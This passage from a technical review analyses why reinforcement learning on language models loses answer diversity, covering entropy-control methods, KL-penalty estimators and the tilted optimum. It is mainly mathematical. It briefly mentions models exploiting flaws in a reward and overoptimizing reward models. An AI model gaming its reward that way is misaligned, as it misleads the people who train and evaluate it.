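Petrenko and colleagues also found that numerical rounding can reverse the entropy trend. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, a format in which neighbouring values near −5 are 0.031 apart. Rounding can therefore shift the ratio between new and old probabilities by up to about 3%. It biases the measured ratio upwards, so rewarded tokens reach the upper clipping limit too early.

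Rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. But when the researchers removed it and switched to a more precise number format, entropy in one set of runs rose rapidly instead of collapsing. Entropy comparisons between studies that use different software therefore need caution.

**On-policy entropy flow optimization (OPEFO).** In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu and colleagues estimate how much each token's update will change entropy and divide the tokens into those that raise it and those that lower it. If the estimated increases add up to U and the decreases to D, the method multiplies the first group's updates by 1 + λ and the second group's by 1 − λ, with

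λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

With U = 1 and D = 3, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 50.7% for Clip-Cov and 45.5% for GRPO with eight updates per batch.

Most of OPEFO's gain over GRPO came from making only one update per batch. GRPO with the same schedule already reached 50.1%, although its entropy still collapsed. That GRPO run also used a higher learning rate than the eight-update runs.

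An ablation with λ fixed at 0.001, its average value during training, scored 49.8%, so the fixed λ did not improve on the one-update baseline of 50.1%. Xu and colleagues count the result as an improvement, but their ablation table mistakenly lists the eight-update result, 45.5%, as the one-update baseline.

**Gaussian-kernel reweighting.** In *Taming Extreme Tokens*, Wang and colleagues calculate the same score as Clip-Cov but reduce the weight of extreme tokens gradually:

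weight = exp( −score² / (2σ²) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Before a final rescaling, a token whose score is one standard deviation from zero keeps 61% of its weight, and a token three standard deviations from zero keeps 1%. The method squares the score, so it suppresses extreme updates whether they raise or lower entropy. This stabilizes entropy without pushing it in a particular direction.

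Average accuracy rose from 52.6% with GRPO to 55.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 44.1% to 46.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Clip-Cov scored 53.6% and 44.7%, respectively. For the smaller model, four more correct answers on the 40-problem AMC benchmark account for 2.0 of the 2.7 points gained over GRPO. The steadier accuracy during training is more persuasive, since accuracy on MATH-500 stayed between 86.2% and 87.0% from step 100 to step 200, while under GRPO it fell by more than five points.

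### Does preserving entropy improve accuracy?

The interventions leave little doubt that changing token updates can control entropy, but the evidence that higher entropy improves accuracy is weaker. Cui and colleagues themselves saw no relationship between performance and the entropy level they maintained.

In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, Clip-Cov and plain GRPO had the same average accuracy in mathematics, although their entropies differed by a factor of more than ten. On two benchmarks outside mathematics, GRPO averaged slightly higher, at 21.1% compared with 19.5% for Clip-Cov. Another method, which adds an entropy term to the advantage, slightly worsened the entropy collapse but reached 45.5% in mathematics, above both Clip-Cov and GRPO.

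The number of updates per batch also complicates the comparisons. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov outperformed GRPO in runs that reused each batch for several updates. Xu and colleagues' run with one update per batch came within a point of both methods without preserving entropy. Some of the apparent benefit of higher entropy may therefore come from reducing the damage caused by reusing old samples.

The evidence that higher entropy helps is somewhat stronger for coverage, measured by Pass@k. When Jin and colleagues raised the final entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all but one of their methods also raised its Pass@64 in mathematics. The exception was a tighter lower clipping limit, which raised entropy to 0.047 but lowered Pass@64 to 69.4%. The pattern did not hold for Llama, where training only on rewarded tokens gave the lowest entropy but a Pass@64 of 58.8%, higher than GRPO's 57.4%. More entropy can also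 reduce coverage. In runs by Xu and colleagues, a fixed entropy bonus led to uncontrolled entropy growth and the lowest Pass@32 on all four benchmarks tested.

The strongest evidence for preserving entropy comes from training models on a second task. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either AppWorld or competition mathematics, then on the other. Models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those first trained with REPO-R kept exploring and did better. This held in both orders, with three runs each. A model can therefore score well on its first task and still have lost some of its ability to learn another.

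None of these methods is designed to reach the tilted optimum. Several controllers hold entropy near its initial level, but the optimum often has lower entropy than the reference model. In the three-answer example at the start, the reference model has an entropy of 0.90 nats, while a policy that is always correct can have at most 0.69, with its probability split evenly between the two correct answers. A controller that kept entropy at 0.90 would force the policy to be wrong at least 7% of the time. The conflict may be milder in language models, which can vary their wording far more, but a stable entropy curve still does not show whether correct answers have kept their original proportions.

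## Trained policies compared with the tilted optimum

A KL penalty gives training a single target, the tilted optimum. Whether a policy can end up beyond that target depends on where the regularized update comes to rest. For one choice with separate logits, an exact gradient step on the KL-regularized objective is

Δz(a) = η × π(a) × ( A(a) − β × (ℓ(a) − KL) )

Here ℓ(a) is log(π(a)/ref(a)), and KL, the policy's divergence from the reference model, is the average of ℓ under the policy. The penalty lowers the effective advantage of answers whose probability has grown the most relative to the reference model and raises it for answers whose probability has lagged.

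### The only resting point

With finite logits, every action has nonzero probability, so the update stops only when the large bracket is zero for every action. The reward minus βℓ is then the same for all actions, which is the condition given earlier for the tilted optimum. The same argument applies to every context of a tabular policy that generates token by token. Exact training run to convergence therefore cannot produce a policy more concentrated than the optimum.

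*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the regularized objective has a unique maximizer, which gives every action some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But that probability can be one part in 10^43, and the proof doesn't cover the policy's path to the maximizer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, argues that the penalty prevents collapse only if it is carefully tuned. For equally rewarded answers, every positive β gives the right optimum, but β affects how far the policy strays before reaching it, and for how long.

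### Overshoot and slow return

The penalty has no effect on the first step, so the likelier correct answer gains more probability than the rarer one. When the penalty later counteracts this, the rarer answer recovers slowly because its probability is low.

The table follows the earlier example (A and B correct, C wrong, starting at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2) with β = 0.01. The values come from integrating the update rule numerically with very small steps.

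| Training time (approximate) | A | B | C | Ratio A to B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 70 | 0.901 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 270 | 0.928 | 0.070 | 0.002 | 13 | 0.27 |
| 770 | 0.898 | 0.101 | 0.001 | 8.9 | 0.33 |
| 1,370 | 0.818 | 0.181 | below 0.001 | 4.5 | 0.48 |
| 1,970 | 0.773 | 0.227 | below 0.001 | 3.4 | 0.54 |
| Tilted optimum | 0.750 | 0.250 | almost 0 | 3 | 0.56 |

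The ratio peaks at about 13, when accuracy is already 99.8%. Undoing most of the excess takes another 1,700 units of training time, during which accuracy rises by less than 0.2 points. A developer who stops when accuracy levels off would therefore stop near the point of greatest concentration. Tracking the regularized objective would not reveal the excess either, because the objective rises throughout and is already 0.994 when the ratio peaks, against a maximum of 0.998.

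Once wrong answers have almost disappeared, the return follows a simple rule. Let e be the log ratio of A to B minus its value under the reference model. Then e shrinks at the rate

2β × π(A) × π(B) × e

Halving e would take about 530 units of time if B stayed at 7%, and about 185 if it stayed at 25%. A smaller β slows the return both directly and by letting B fall further first.

Natural gradient keeps e at zero. After training time t, its policy is the tilted optimum for the coefficient β/(1 − exp(−βt)). This coefficient is always larger than β, so the policy does not overshoot, and stopping early leaves it less concentrated than the target.

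So with an exact penalty, the softmax dynamics can explain excess concentration only while training is unfinished. Language-model runs may well be unfinished in this sense, but we cannot convert their step counts into the table's time units, because training changes a network's logits only indirectly, through its weights. One sign of unfinished training would be entropy that falls below its final level and then recovers while accuracy barely changes, although entropy can also recover for other reasons, as the cycles in trained agents show.

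The small sequence model by Dymetman fits this account. In the version with a sufficient policy class, every context has its own logits, so the collapse must be a long delay rather than a resting point of the exact update. The update rule also suggests why starting from the solution for a moderate β helped, because that solution gives wrong answers little probability and the drift depends on wrong answers.

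### Penalties that differ from the stated KL

Many training runs do not follow the gradient of the penalty they state. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so algorithms estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined two common estimators. With r = ref/π for the sampled token, they are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

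Both give the right divergence on average, but the average gradient depends on where the programmer puts the estimate. It can go into the reward, where it changes the advantages, or into the loss, where the software differentiates it directly. Shah and colleagues compared the four combinations on fresh samples:

| Estimator and place | Average gradient of the penalty | Training of language models |
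|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | That of the stated KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of the opposite KL at each token | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average because the reference model does not depend on the trained parameters, and the gradient of log π averages to zero. Such a run trains as if β were zero, with extra noise. Shah and colleagues confirmed that the runs that stayed stable performed much like runs without a penalty. The right comparison for them is the reference model restricted to correct answers, whatever β is set in the configuration file.

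GRPO puts K3 in the loss. For a single choice, the penalty then changes each logit by

ηβ × ( ref(a) − π(a) )

Without the factor π(a), this penalty restores rare answers much faster. Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and training has reduced the second to 0.001. The stated KL raises that answer's logit by 0.006β per unit of time, while K3 in the loss raises it by 0.249β. In the example in the table, the ratio would peak at about 11 and fall back to 4.5 after about 900 units of time, compared with 1,370.

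These are averages, however. An answer with probability 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. Almost all of the correction comes from those rare draws, each with a weight of 250, so most updates barely change the answer's probability.

The resting point changes too. Setting the full update to zero gives

π(a) = β × ref(a) / ( β + J − r(a) )

where J is the policy's expected reward. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same form for an objective that penalizes the divergence in the opposite direction. In the example with β = 0.01, this policy keeps 0.2% on the wrong answer, far more than the tilted optimum does. It still preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers, which makes that ratio a more robust test than a comparison of entropies.

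For answers with many tokens, K3 in the loss also doesn't account for how an early token changes which later contexts the model reaches, so its fixed point need not have this form for whole answers.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and found that K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions. They did not compare the proportions among correct answers, so the experiment does not show which penalty keeps a model closer to its optimum.

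When the samples come from an older version of the policy, none of the four combinations has the right average gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights that each form of the penalty needs in this case.

### No penalty, or a moving reference

Without a penalty, the standard for comparison is the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to correct answers. Dymetman points out that KL(π ‖ filtered) is infinite for any policy π that gives wrong answers any probability (as every ordinary language model does), but the reverse divergence, KL(filtered ‖ π), is finite. A simpler option is to discard the trained model's wrong answers and compare the proportions of the remaining answers with those in the filtered model.

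In a course lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert argues that sampling from the current policy biases training towards solutions with a small KL divergence, even without a penalty. This is partly true in the example. Policy gradient moves towards the policy that always answers A, which has a divergence of 0.51, rather than the one that always answers B, which has a divergence of 1.61. But the filtered model is also always correct, and its divergence is only 0.22.

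In practice, a weak penalty often has nearly the same effect as no penalty. Dymetman compares two policies for a task with three correct answers. One is 93% accurate and almost matches the filtered model's proportions, while the other is 98% accurate but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. A calculation from these policies shows that the second scores higher on the regularized objective for any β below about 0.064. The optimum scores higher than either, but a training process that can reach only policies like these two would lead to the concentrated one.

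Some recipes keep a penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If each round reaches its optimum, the tilts multiply. After m rounds, the policy is

π(a) = ref(a) × exp( m × r(a)/β ) / Z

which is the tilted optimum of the original reference model with β/m in place of β. Two rounds at β = 1 lead to the optimum for β = 0.5. With graded rewards, a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two answers by 2.7 in one round and by 22,000 in ten. Anyone who compared the final policy with the optimum for the stated β would find it far too concentrated, although every round had worked perfectly.

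Equally rewarded answers keep their probability ratio through any number of rounds, provided each round reaches its optimum. Ending a round early can change the ratio permanently. If the developer resets the reference at time 270 in the table, the next penalty pulls the policy toward a ratio of 13, and nothing returns it to 3.

Regular resets of the reference can still be worthwhile because, as Shah and colleagues note, they can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. The method by Zhang and colleagues also updates its reference repeatedly. For image generation, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* that a reference that follows the current model too closely allows drift to build up and can encourage the model to exploit flaws in the reward. They add a second penalty for moving away from the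 fixed pretrained model. In the tabular setting, this second penalty would determine the final policy, because the penalty for moving away from the updated reference vanishes once the reference has caught up with the policy.

### Is the optimum itself collapsed?

GX-Chen and colleagues offer a rival explanation, in which diversity falls because training optimizes the objective as specified. In the ICLR 2026 abstract, they write that the objective induces diversity collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

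For unequal rewards, their simulations support them. In one, a policy chose among 100 tokens with two good regions. The first had a reward of 0.75, and the second had a reward of 1.0 but was less likely under the reference policy. The formula for the optimum predicts that the preferred region switches at

β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.13

where 4.05 and 5.95 are the surprises of the two regions under the reference policy. The trained policy did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

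In another simulation with equal rewards, one answer was 15 times as likely as another under the reference policy and remained 15 times as likely after training. This shows that a softmax policy can reach the right ratio. However, the simulation is only a mild test of overshoot because the policy started from equal probabilities rather than from the reference, so neither correct answer had a lead for policy gradient to extend. GX-Chen and colleagues also used Adam, which weakens the probability factor in a tabular policy.

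Their account is sufficient when the reference model already strongly prefers one correct answer, or when rewards differ and the penalty is weak. The difference in rewards can be very small. If a grader accepts every copy of A but wrongly rejects 1% of the copies of B, the expected rewards differ by 0.01, and at β = 0.001 the optimum multiplies the ratio of A to B by about 22,000. A length penalty that lowers B's reward by 0.01 relative to A's would have the same effect. A researcher therefore has to check that the rewards are equal before attributing a changed ratio to the training dynamics.

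With graded rewards, a trained model can also be much less concentrated than its optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a learned reward model, and GRPO raised the average training reward from 10.9 to 14.8. At a β of 0.001, a one-point reward gap would multiply the ratio of two answers' probabilities by exp(1,000), so the optimum would give nearly all its probability to the top-scoring answer. Yet the trained model produced an average of 3.96 distinct kinds of answer in ten answers to a prompt, almost the same as the base model's 4.01. Training therefore stopped well short of the optimum, unless the penalty was far stronger than usual. Early stopping can leave a model less concentrated than its optimum when rewards are graded, but more concentrated when answers are equally rewarded.

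The result that is hardest to reconcile with the rival account comes from the same group. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They trained with several values of β and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most, but not all, of those runs settled on 1, the more likely answer under the base model.

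All these runs had the same optimal ratio of 1s to 2s because the rewards were equal and the reference model was the same. Runs that settled on opposite answers therefore cannot all have reached the optimum, whatever the base model's ratio was. Sampled policy gradients would produce this pattern, with chance deciding some of the runs and the initial lead deciding most. The experiment does not separate the effect of the softmax from other causes, such as shared weights, the optimizer or the way the software estimated the penalty.

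GX-Chen and colleagues fix the problem by changing the target. Their method, MARA, gives each good answer y the reward

R(z) + β × ( log ref(z) − log ref(y) )

where z is a good answer that the reference model finds likely. The optimum then spreads its probability evenly over the good answers, and many runs on the task did learn to produce 1s and 2s about equally often. This is a useful method, but its success does not show that the old target caused the collapse, because new rewards also change the path. In a group where every answer is correct, GRPO normally has nothing to learn from. With MARA, a group with four 1s and four 2s has slightly unequal rewards, and dividing by their standard deviation would turn the difference into advantages of +1 and −1, however small β is.

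The same difficulty affects explanations that blame the direction of the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes GRPO's loss of variety to the mode-seeking behaviour of the reverse KL, which the standard objective uses. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticizes the field's focus on the reverse KL. But minimizing the forward KL from the tilted optimum to a tabular policy changes each logit by η(π*(a) − π(a)), again without the probability factor. In the example, the ratio of A to B would rise only to about 3.4 before returning to 3. The forward KL should therefore increase diversity whether the loss of variety comes from the direction of the divergence or from the probability factor.

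### Measuring the distance in trained models

For rewards of 0 and 1, anyone can measure the distance from the tilted optimum without listing all the answers. Suppose the reference model solves a problem with probability p and the trained model with probability μ. Dymetman shows that the smallest divergence that achieves this accuracy is

κ(μ) = μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p))

and that only the tilted optimum with accuracy μ attains it. The trained model's actual divergence from the reference, minus κ(μ), is exactly its divergence from that optimum. Raising accuracy from 25% to 90% requires 0.95 nats, for instance, and even perfect accuracy requires only 1.39. A model at 90% with a whole-answer divergence of 10 nats would be about 9 nats away from the optimum.

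Researchers would have to do this calculation separately for each problem, since pooling problems of different difficulty makes κ too small. The result also includes changes unrelated to concentration, such as a new writing style, so it is an upper limit on how much the softmax dynamics could contribute.

Best-of-n sampling gives a second point of comparison. It draws n answers from the reference model and keeps one with the highest reward. When rewards are 0 or 1 and ties are broken at random, the correct answers it keeps have the same distribution as the reference model's correct answers. Best-of-n is therefore also a tilted optimum, with accuracy 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the example, best-of-3 reaches 99.2% accuracy and keeps A three times as likely as B, whereas the policy in the table makes A ten times as likely as B at almost the same accuracy.

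The best-known comparison of this kind is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which used graded rewards and plotted reward against KL divergence for reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence. With graded rewards, best-of-n is not exactly a tilted optimum, because it favours answers by rank rather than by the size of the reward. But no policy can earn more reward than the tilted optimum at the same divergence, so a method that earns less than best-of-n at the same divergence must also fall short of the optimum. The curves can't be used to identify the cause, because drift in style through shared weights and a growing lead of some good answers over others would both raise the divergence.

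The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, assumes that no two answers tie, so it doesn't apply to 0/1 rewards. For best-of-3 in the example, it gives 0.43 nats, while the true value is 0.19. Using it would make reinforcement learning look better than it is in this comparison.

Pass@k results provide evidence from much larger models. At the tilted optimum for 0/1 rewards, the chance of success on every problem is at least as high as under the reference model, so Pass@k cannot fall for any k. Li and colleagues describe such falls as frequent. A fall on training problems would prove that the model missed the optimum, but a fall on new problems would not, because the objective does not include them.

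However, a fall in Pass@k does not show that one correct answer has crowded out another. With independent samples, Pass@k on a problem depends only on the total probability of correct answers, so moving probability from one correct answer to another leaves it unchanged. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and training changes this to 100% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, while Pass@64 falls from almost 100% to 50% because the model now always answers the second problem incorrectly.

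Few experiments isolate the softmax, and those that do are small. The closest is the control in *Wrong the Same Way*, which gave each multiplication problem its own parameters and still drifted away from the optimum's ratio. Mittal and colleagues trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters towards several targets with known formulas, but they compared accuracy and stability rather than distance from the targets. One target was the base model's most likely answer, with no reward for correctness. Qwen2.5-3B trained on this target reached 63.5% on MATH-500 but fell to 19.6% by the end of training, while training on correctness ended at 66.9%. Sharpening the base model alone therefore does not reproduce the benefits of reinforcement learning.

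The update rule does allow a test that separates the softmax drift from sharpening, if a problem has at least three correct answers. Sharpening raises all probabilities to the same power, so every gap widens. Under exact policy gradient without a penalty, the leader runs away, but the runners-up have low probabilities and their logits soon stop moving. If three correct answers start in the ratio 4:2:1, the shares of the correct probability when the leader reaches 90% are:

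| | First | Second | Third | Ratio of second to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum (leader stays at 57%) | 57% | 29% | 14% | 2 |
| Policy gradient | 90% | 7.4% | 2.6% | 2.8 |
| Sharpening | 90% | 9.1% | 0.9% | 9.9 |

Policy gradient never pushes the last ratio above 3, however long training lasts, whereas sharpening can raise it without limit. Sampling noise would obscure the difference in any single run, so the test would need many runs or many prompts. It would also need tasks like the choice between 1 and 2, where a researcher can count every correct answer.
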